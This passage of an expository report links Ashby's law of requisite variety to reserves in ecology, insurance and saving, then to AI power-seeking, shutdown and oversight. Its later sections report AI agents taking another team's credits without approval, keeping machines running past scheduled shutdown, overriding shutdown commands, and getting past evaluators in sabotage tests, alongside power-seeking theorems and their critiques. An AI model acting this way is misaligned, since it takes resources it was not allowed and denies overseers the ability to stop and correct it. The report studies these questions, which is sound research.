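where *r* is the average yearly growth rate and V is its variance from year to year. Random catastrophes that kill a fixed proportion also lead to a power of K.

When *r* and V are both 0.1, *c* is 1. A population with a ceiling of 1,000 animals then lasts about 20,000 years on average, and one with a ceiling of 10,000 lasts about 200,000, so lasting ten times as long takes a ceiling ten times as high. If *r* is 0.02 and V is still 0.1, the population grows on average, but *c* is negative because a run of bad years does more harm than an equal run of good years can repair. The population then lasts about 176 years with a ceiling of 1,000 and only about 405 with a ceiling of a million. Lasting ten times as long would take a ceiling larger than any planet could feed.

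The slow logarithmic rise holds for shocks of a fixed size, so a designer has to ask whether a larger reserve would also suffer larger shocks. Dividing the reserve among several places helps if no single shock reaches them all. A merchant with one warehouse may therefore gain a good deal from a second, while the cistern's owner gains nothing from a second tank.

### Insurers that pay out their surplus

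Insurers have studied accumulating shocks for more than a century, because an insurance company faces the same problem as the cistern. In the standard Cramér–Lundberg model, premiums come in at a constant rate and claims of random size arrive at random times. If premiums exceed average claims, an insurer that starts with a reserve *u* has a chance of at most e^(−Ru) of ever running out of money, where R depends on that excess and on the sizes of the claims.

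Suppose an insurer receives one claim a month on average, claim sizes are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 million, and premiums bring in 1.2 million a month. Then R is 1/6 per million, and the exact chance of ruin with a reserve of u million is e^(−u/6)/1.2. A reserve of 12 million leaves an 11 per cent chance of ruin, 24 million leaves 1.5 per cent and 36 million leaves 0.2 per cent. The exponential bound holds only if very large claims are rare enough. If the chance of a claim falls off only as a power of its size, a larger reserve reduces the chance of ruin far less.

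Like the uncapped cistern, the reserve of an insurer that escapes ruin in this model grows without limit. Shareholders would not accept this, so the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed in 1957 that a company should maximise the value of the dividends it pays before ruin, with later dividends counting for less. He used the same model as the gambler's ruin, in which the reserve rises or falls by one at each step. As *Optimal Dividend Payment in De Finetti Models* (2020) explains, he proved that the best policy is to set a fixed barrier and pay out everything above it. The barrier caps the reserve as the rim caps the cistern, so ruin is certain under this policy.

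De Finetti's formula gives the best barrier for a company that gains 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4:

| Loss of value when a payment comes one step later | Best barrier | Average steps until ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9 | 517 |
| 0.1 per cent | 21 | 74,700 |
| 0.01 per cent | 33 | 9.7 million |

Every tenfold increase in patience raises the barrier by 12 units. Without discounting, there is no finite barrier, because waiting for one more unit of safety is always worthwhile. A company that discounts even slightly stops growing at some finite size, even though its shocks accumulate and it hopes to last indefinitely.

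A company can also pay dividends while keeping its chance of ruin within a limit, which a financial supervisor might set. *Optimal Dividend Payment in De Finetti Models* describes policies in which the company pays dividends at one barrier until its reserve falls to a chosen lower level, then moves to another barrier at least as high. For the company to keep paying forever and still have some chance of surviving, its barriers must rise without limit, like the stages of the growing cistern. The paper also mentions capital injections, in which the owners refill the reserve when it runs out, as another way to avoid certain ruin.

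### Savers with and without patience

Economists ask the same question about people with uncertain incomes who save against bad years. The strongest result in favour of endless accumulation comes from Chamberlain and Wilson (2000), in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*. Their consumer lives for ever, gets less satisfaction from each extra unit of spending than from the one before, and discounts future satisfaction at a constant rate. What happens depends mainly on how the interest on savings compares with that discount rate:

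- If the long-run interest rate is higher than the discount rate, spending grows without limit, provided that the consumer has some income at some time.
- If the two rates are equal and the income is certain, spending normally rises to a finite level and stays there.
- If the two rates are equal and the income is uncertain enough, spending grows without limit with probability 1.

"Uncertain enough" means that at every moment the total value of future income has at least a fixed chance of falling outside any sufficiently narrow range. A consumer who cannot borrow cannot spend more than they hold, so their wealth must also grow without limit.

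The case of equal rates is surprising, because uncertainty alone makes the difference between a finite level and an infinite one. Chamberlain and Wilson reasoned as follows:

1. Consider what one more unit of savings is worth to the consumer. If this were expected to rise, the consumer would do better by saving more now, so under the best plan it is never expected to rise.
2. A positive quantity that is never expected to rise must settle down in the end, by a theorem of the American mathematician Joseph Doob.
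3. Suppose it settles at some value above zero. Spending then settles too, at a nearly constant level.
4. Constant spending out of an uncertain income makes savings drift away from any fixed level. They cannot fall below zero, so there is some chance that they grow without limit.
5. A consumer with unlimited savings would spend more, which contradicts step 3. So the value of another unit must fall to zero, and this happens only if spending grows without limit.

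The argument works only if the consumer lives forever. Chamberlain and Wilson give the example of a consumer who plans for a fixed number of years. Each year's income is the previous year's multiplied by a random factor that averages 1, and satisfaction is a quadratic function of spending. This consumer does best by spending each year's income in full, however uncertain that income is. Chamberlain and Wilson also admit that they found no explanation of the endless case that doesn't rely on the theorem in step 2.

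An older result by Schechtman shows that with no interest, no discounting and no borrowing, a consumer's spending settles near average income while savings grow without limit. This saver is the most like a regulator because it uses wealth purely as a buffer. The cistern with a 50 per cent chance of a light day suggests that the growth could be slow, since its shocks cancel on average and the reserve it needs rises with the square root of time.

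Most people are less patient than the consumers in these theorems. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, analyse consumers who would run down their savings if their income were certain, but who become more cautious as their savings shrink. Caution and impatience balance at a target ratio of wealth to normal income. Consumers below the target can expect their ratio to rise, and those above it can expect theirs to fall. Economists call this buffer-stock saving. If income doubles over a lifetime, the target level of wealth also doubles, so the target ratio stays the same.

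The target exists if the consumer is impatient enough compared with the growth of income. Suppose savings earn 3 per cent a year, satisfaction a year from now counts for 0.96 of satisfaction today, normal income grows by 3 per cent a year, and the consumer has a typical dislike of risk (a coefficient of 2). With no lasting shocks to income, the test is whether

√(1.03 × 0.96)/1.03 ≈ 0.965

is below 1, which it is. Lasting random shocks to income with a standard deviation of 10 per cent raise the figure to 0.975, and there is still a target. With a standard deviation of 20 per cent it becomes 1.005, and the target may disappear.

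Carroll and Shanker present a case like this, with the variance of the lasting shocks four times as large as in their standard example. They explain that the consumer's ratio of wealth to income grows because income sometimes falls permanently. Greater caution doesn't explain the growth, since a very rich consumer hardly worries about wages. The ratio for the population as a whole remains stable because people whose income has fallen count for less in the total.

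An impatient consumer's spending can grow without limit, even though the interest rate is below the discount rate. Chamberlain and Wilson cite an example by Schechtman and Escudero, and note that a condition on the consumer's tastes rules this out.

### From reserves to regulators

These results are about insurers, savers and animals. Applying them to Ashby's regulators is this report's inference, which uses the running total of past shocks to connect a reserve to a repertoire of responses. After *n* days of shocks of plus or minus 1, the total can take *n* + 1 different values, so its variety is log₂(*n* + 1) bits, or 6.7 bits after 100 days and 13.3 after 10,000. A regulator that must offset the whole total at some later date faces a growing number of possible disturbances, even though each day brings only two. If the two shocks are equally common, the typical size of the total also grows,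 from about 10 after 100 days to about 100 after 10,000. The information the regulator needs therefore grows slowly, and the physical means it needs grow faster.

The total of the shocks matters only if nothing cancels them. The 3-cubic-metre pump cancels each day's effect overnight, so both requirements stay constant. Whether shocks accumulate therefore depends on the regulator as well as on its surroundings. Installing the better pump is a one-time expense that avoids the recurring expense of enlarging the cistern.

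Even with the weaker pump, unlimited growth follows only if the household insists on a chance of never running dry, has no better use for the money and land that a bigger cistern takes up, and can expect no outside help. If a tanker can come whenever the cistern is empty, the 12-cubic-metre cistern serves indefinitely, with a delivery about every five years. A hospital can often rely on a neighbouring hospital in this way, but an animal that has used up its fat has no such backup. Ashby's organisms are therefore closer to the conditions for growth than most machines are. But every extra kilogram also burdens an animal, which makes it more like de Finetti's company than like the cistern that keeps all its water.

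The speeds can also be used to test a claim that a regulator has grown because shocks accumulate. If the household's shocks are of fixed size and its supply exceeds its needs on average, a life a thousand times longer justifies adding about 17 units to its cistern, not making the cistern a thousand times larger. If an organisation's reserves multiply from one decade to the next, it must be facing shocks that grow with its size, running short of supply, competing with rivals, or accumulating reserves for reasons other than regulation.

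## Whether needing capacity makes an AI system seek it

Ashby's law sets a condition for successful regulation, but it does not imply that a regulator lacking the required capacity will seek more. The regulator may fail instead. A household whose cistern is too small gets a bigger one only if someone notices the shortage, knows of a remedy and thinks it worth the money. The argument that a reliable AI system will gather computing power, money and equipment depends on the assumption that the system would notice its own shortage, know of a remedy and judge it worthwhile.

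### A controller that can rent a heater

Suppose that a controller decides each evening how to heat a workshop the next day. The weather may be mild, cold or extreme, and the present heater is too weak for extreme weather. The controller can leave the heater off, turn it on, or obtain a larger one for the day. The table gives the owner's costs in pounds, including fuel, rent and frost damage:

| Weather | Off | On | Obtain a larger heater |
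|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Cold | 50 | 2 | 32 |
| Extreme | 200 | 102 | 32 |

The controller picks the action with the lowest average cost, given its forecast. With a 40 per cent chance of extreme weather and a 60 per cent chance of cold, "off" costs 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 200 = £110 on average, "on" costs 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 102 = £42, and the larger heater costs £32. The controller therefore obtains the larger heater, but only under three conditions:

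1. The action must be available. Without the third column, the controller turns on the present heater, and the workshop freezes on extreme days.
2. Extreme weather must be in the forecast, and likely enough. On a day that will be either cold or extreme, "on" costs £2 plus £100 times the chance of extreme weather, so the larger heater is worthwhile only when that chance is above 30 per cent.
3. The alternatives must cost more. If the controller can also close the workshop for the day, at a cost of £25 in any weather, it does that instead.

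In every version, keeping the workshop warm in extreme weather requires a larger heater. That need depends on a single row of the table, but the controller's choice also depends on the other rows and columns and on the forecast. A plain thermostat has no third column and no forecast, so it never obtains a heater.

The controller may also rent a heater it hardly needs. If renting one added £1 to the day's costs instead of £30, the controller would do so whenever the chance of extreme weather was above 1 per cent.

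A regulator can even look for capacity without a forecast. Ashby described a player in a game who keeps the same strategy while the payment is satisfactory and changes it when the payment falls below a critical value, and he called such systems ultrastable. Suppose a controller works this way, and only one of its twenty strategies, ordering a larger heater, keeps the workshop warm in extreme weather. If it picks a strategy at random after each failure, it finds the right one after about twenty tries on average, without a model of why the workshop was cold. But someone must have included ordering a heater among the twenty strategies, and the controller stops searching once the workshop is warm.

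Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which concerns the conditions that must hold if something is to serve a certain end. Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts, whose ends come from designers, trainers and users, as the purpose of a bed comes from the people who make and use it. He concludes that long-term ends give AI systems robust tendencies towards such things as gaining resources, and that people should manage these tendencies and not expect to eliminate them. This conclusion needs a further premise. A bed for a heavy sleeper must be made of strong wood, but it has no tendency to get stronger wood. An artefact can have such a tendency only if it chooses among actions, some of which would supply what it lacks.

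### When being switched off counts as a disturbance

Suppose the owner switches the controller off one January evening and the workshop cools to 5 °C. If the controller's task is to keep the workshop between 19 and 21 °C whatever happens, switching it off is a disturbance, just as a frost would be, and complete regulation requires countering it. If the task is to keep the workshop in that range only while the owner leaves the controller on, then being off at the owner's request is in the acceptable set, and the controller has nothing to counter.

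Ashby pointed out that we can often draw the boundary of a system in several ways, and here we can place the owner in at least three. The owner can be outside the regulator, as a source of disturbance like the weather. The owner can also be part of a larger regulator that regulates both the temperature and the fuel bill, and then switching off is one of its responses. Or the owner can be C, the person in Ashby's scheme who sets the target, and then switching off is an order. To obey it, the controller needs only one more bit of information each time it checks for an order.

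Ashby thought that the choice of boundary would not significantly affect the final conclusions. That is reasonable while the goal stays the same, but moving the owner across the boundary changes the goal. If a designer counts the owner switching the system off as a disturbance, being stopped becomes a failure for the system.

Even then, the controller will resist only if it has an action that prevents the switch-off, can detect that a switch-off is coming, and scores better by resisting than by complying. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal governance of AI agents, similarly points out that text in which a language model resists its own shutdown takes effect only when the surrounding program carries it out. A developer who counts that program as part of the regulator, rather than the model alone, can remove the action as well as look for a remedy in training.

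### Theorems about agents that gain resources

Other researchers have tried to prove directly that needing capacity leads an AI system to seek it. They start from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with many different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. One agent acts in all the regions, and some of its actions use up or produce resources. The agent values the final state of each region separately and chooses the plan with the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

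Suppose an agent cares about a workshop and is indifferent to the field next door. It has 20 kilowatt-hours of stored energy, and its plan for the workshop uses 5. Installing solar panels in the field would take 3 kilowatt-hours and later return 10. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a cheap lunch because it gives back at least as much as it uses. They proved that adding a cheap lunch in a region of indifference never makes the agent's overall plan worse, provided that it uses only resources the plan leaves free. The workshop plan leaves 15 kilowatt-hours free, so the agent loses nothing by covering the field with panels.

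But an agent that loses nothing by taking resources may also gain nothing. If 5 kilowatt-hours already give the best possible result in the workshop, the plans with and without the panels are equally good, and the lemma gives no reason to expect one over the other. The panels have positive value only if the best plan needs more energy than the agent has. Likewise, on the fixed-requirement view, a regulator that has reached its minimum capacity gains nothing from more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares nevertheless expect agents to seize resources unless their goals give them a specific reason not to, because, they argue, resources are never harmful to have. Their model leaves out the growing difficulty of choosing among more actions, which in Heylighen's account eventually makes extra responses a burden.

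They also concluded that an agent indifferent to the region where people live has an incentive to use it for other purposes, and that even an agent that places some value on the region may interfere with it. The strength of this argument is that it does not assume the agent is hostile.

### Turner's result about most goals

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). They concern an agent that moves among a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much a reward one step later counts. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its visit distribution from a state *s* is the discounted number of visits the agent makes to each state if it starts at *s* and follows the policy. F(s) is the set of visit distributions the agent can achieve from *s*, leaving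 out those that no reward function makes the single best choice.

The power of a state is the average, over possible reward functions R, of how well an agent starting there can do:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward of the best policy from *s*. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

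F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every member of F(s′) into a member of F(s). The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the two main theorems for policies that make no random choices:

1. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then at every discount rate *s* has at least as much power as *s*′ for most reward functions.
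2. Suppose that two actions lead to separate regions that no other action at the present state can reach. If the first region offers a copy of everything the second offers, then at every discount rate the first action is at least as likely to be optimal as the second for most reward functions.

In the theorems, "most" means that, for any probability distribution over a finite number of reward functions, at least as many versions of the distribution favour the first option as favour the second. The versions are all those produced by reassigning the rewards among the states.

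The smallest interesting case has a shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, and a room with two states, A and B. The agent enters the room at A and can then stay where it is or move between the two. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. A patient agent wants to end up in the state with reward 2. That state is shutdown in two of the six cases and in the room in the other four, so entering the room is optimal twice as often. An agent with γ below 1/2 prefers shutdown in a third case, when shutdown has reward 1, A has 0 and B has 2, because it will not wait a step for the larger reward. The count is then three to three, which the theorem allows. If the rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 and the room has 2/3. With ten connected states in the room, its power is 10/11.

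Ashby fixed the goal, such as a temperature between 19 and 21 °C, and asked how many responses the regulator needs as the disturbances become more varied. Turner and colleagues instead fix the surroundings and ask which action is best as the goal varies. Their theorems allow for chance events, but the result does not depend on how many kinds there are, and the room example has none. Their notion of power is closest to Ashby's case of a controller who may order a new target at any time, since a thermostat with a known goal does not need to be ready for the other goals it might have had.

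Turner and colleagues stated their theorems for optimal policies and expected later work to extend them to policies that real systems learn. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found that the agent need not be optimal as long as its decision process is retargetable, which means roughly that changing its settings can direct it to other outcomes just as easily. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assumed that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that when such an agent has to choose whether to shut down in a new situation, it is likely to avoid shutdown.

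### What the critics dispute

Thorstad separates two claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, and that many agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many things, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Similarly, needing a larger heater is different from obtaining one. Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

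He raises three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The first is that the theorems cover only keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents would go on to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Secondly, the theorems depend on how we describe shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can enter but not leave, and where it only counts sheep. In the room example, a Dreamland with ten connected states holds the highest of twelve different rewards in 10 cases out of 12. By the same counting, most patient agents will go to Dreamland. If that is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike, then counting states is not a good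 guide to its behaviour.

A defender could reply that differences among the states outside Dreamland matter to many goals, while differences among the sheep do not. That is plausible, but it depends on a judgment about which goals are likely, and the theorems were meant to hold without such judgments.

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. A person who helps an old lady across the street would, under one reshuffling, prefer to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions increases the number of reshufflings that favour crime, but does not make the person more likely to commit a crime. Counting reshufflings is informative only if the process that formed the agent's values could easily have produced the reshuffled values instead.

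Krakovna and Kramar answer part of this objection because they model the training process. But their result still depends on which of the goals consistent with training the agent is likely to learn. For example, the training rewards might fit both "keep the workshop warm" and "keep the workshop warm while the owner wants it".

An earlier paper, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), criticises theorems that assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. It cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, which studies agents with randomly selected desires. Thorstad reports that such agents share only a few biases: towards preserving their options, preserving their present desires and leaving less of the future to chance. The last is close to regulation in Ashby's sense, since a regulator reduces the variety of outcomes. But it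 is a bias in what an agent chooses, and Gallow derived it from decision theory, not from requisite variety.

Despite these objections, defenders still hold qualified versions of the thesis. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), limits the claim to systems that plan strategically, understand their situation and pursue problematic objectives. He expects such systems to act on incentives to gain power by default, though he takes seriously the possibility that developers could train them not to. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He thinks the claim may have limited use for prediction, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power until we know something about its goals. The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a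 good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

On this account, the prediction of power-seeking applies poorly to a heating controller, however varied its weather, because its choices would not bring it anywhere near such power. The amount of power a system could gain matters more than the number of disturbances it faces.

### Experiments on need and shortcuts

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether AI agents break rules when doing so helps them finish a job. They gave ten AI models seven simulated office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service was about to slow down for lack of money. The agent could cut its use and request an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. In others, the shortcut kept a machine running after its scheduled shutdown. Each model did each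 task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. Programs checked what the agent had done, without relying on its own account.

The agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The conditions made a large difference:

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
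| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, but with the rule stated vaguely | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route is like extreme weather in the workshop, because the agent can no longer finish the task by ordinary means. This need raised the rate of taking the shortcut about ninefold, but in the other 173 blocked runs the agents did not take it. In one task, for example, GPT-5.5 reported that the budget was still short and left the work incomplete.

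In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. When they also had an approved way to report that they were stuck, which resembles the option of closing the workshop, they took the shortcut in only 4 of 18. Simply reminding them of the rule had the same effect.

The study also bears on Thorstad's argument that modern language models are unlikely to pursue badly specified goals because they understand human values. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave moral reasons. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that in 69 of 83 clear shortcut cases, the agent had opened the relevant rules or a document about them before breaking them. Their tasks were far less serious than Thorstad's example, and an agent can open a file without understanding it. Still, a good answer to a question about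 rules is weak evidence of how an agent will act when following a rule would keep it from finishing a task.

Earlier tests looked at shutdown alone. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of such research, the models sometimes overrode the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. *The Law of Stop* reports that they resisted more when the instruction was in the developer's general instructions than when it was in the user's message. It concludes that such experiments show the behaviour is possible, but not that it is common.

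Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, which attributed much of the shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions. In Ashby's terms, the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown left it unclear whether stopping halfway was in the acceptable set. If that is right, clearer instructions would remove much of the resistance without changing the models' capacity.

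Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, asked whether training for success makes a model more inclined towards such goals. They gave 16 successive versions of one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the same 76 prompts about matters such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether each answer expressed reasoning of this kind. The share of answers that did was 25.0 per cent after the model had learned from example answers, and 38.2 per cent after it had learned from people's or other models' preferences between answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for answers a program could check, as in mathematics, the share rose to 46.1 per cent early on but fell to 11.8 per cent by the end.

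The share did not keep rising, as it should have if training for success steadily produced a drive for power. The evidence is modest because the test scored what the model wrote, not what it did, and because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average and 55 per cent at the peak.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied need, permission and stakes, and Alparslan and colleagues varied the amount of training, but none of these experiments varied the range of disturbances. To test the claim about requisite variety, an experimenter could give agents the same task with one, ten or a hundred kinds of disturbance, along with a way to obtain more resources. In half of the runs, the agents would start with enough resources to handle every disturbance. If they acquired more as the variety rose even in those runs, variety itself would be the cause. If they did so only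 when their resources fell short, the cause would be need, as in the blocked tasks.

### People as regulators of AI

Ashby's law also applies to people supervising AI systems, with the supervisors as the regulator and the systems' harmful decisions as the disturbances. Because a supervisor's channel capacity is limited, some writers on AI safety infer that people will have to increase their capacity to process information as AI systems grow more complex, perhaps by enhancing their brains. Otherwise, they argue, people will lose control even of an AI system that reports honestly and aims to remain under control.

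Suppose a company's AI agents make 20,000 decisions a day, of which 1 per cent are harmful, with no pattern that would help find them. The uncertainty about each decision is 0.081 bits, so identifying the harmful ones takes about 1,600 bits a day. A supervisor who can approve or reject 200 decisions a day supplies at most 200 bits. If the agents make twice as many decisions next year, the requirement doubles but the supervisor's capacity stays the same.

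This applies the law soundly but leaves out the other ways to meet the requirement. One is to let machines do most of the matching. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, cites practitioners who want machines to absorb the variety while people set boundaries and remain responsible for the consequences. For example, a program might pick out 200 suspicious decisions a day for the supervisor. If 190 of the 200 harmful decisions are among them, the supervisor can stop those 190. The other 10 get through however carefully the supervisor works, so control depends on the program as much as on the person.

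Another option is to reduce the disturbances. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests limiting the speed or scope of AI systems' decisions to what people can supervise. If the agents made only 200 decisions a day, the supervisor could check every one, but the company would lose 99 per cent of the work it gets from them. A rival that accepted less supervision would have an advantage.

People can also use rules that cover many cases at once. A spending limit of £500 blocks every larger payment, whatever the reason for it, so one decision by the supervisor deals with thousands of possible disturbances. The same buffering let one order from a dictator control more than one man's capacity would otherwise allow. It works only for harms that can be detected with a simple rule.

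Raising the supervisors' capacity may also achieve little if they don't use it. *Human-controllable AI* describes how people who watch a reliable system gradually pay less attention and trust its decisions too much. *The Law of Stop* reports that when AI models got past human oversight in sabotage tests, it was as much because the evaluators had become inattentive and trusting as because the models were skilful. A supervisor who approves everything supplies no information, whatever their ability. In the terms of *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, what matters is the supervisor's effective variety.

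The argument for greater human capacity is strongest if an AI system works against its supervisors. Ashby's examples of repeated, regular disturbances then offer little help, because an adversary can look for whatever a filter misses or a rule does not cover. Ashby mentioned competition between regulators only briefly and referred readers to game theory. Supervisors facing an adversary may have to keep improving, as locksmiths do against burglars.

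One response can counter many disturbances, even those from an adversary. An order to stop takes a single bit, and if the system obeys, every kind of misbehaviour ends in the same outcome. The supervisor has to notice in time that something is wrong, but does not need to understand what the system was doing. This works if stopping is acceptable for the task and the system does not resist. For an AI system that runs a hospital's ventilation, stopping is acceptable only if a replacement can take over at once.
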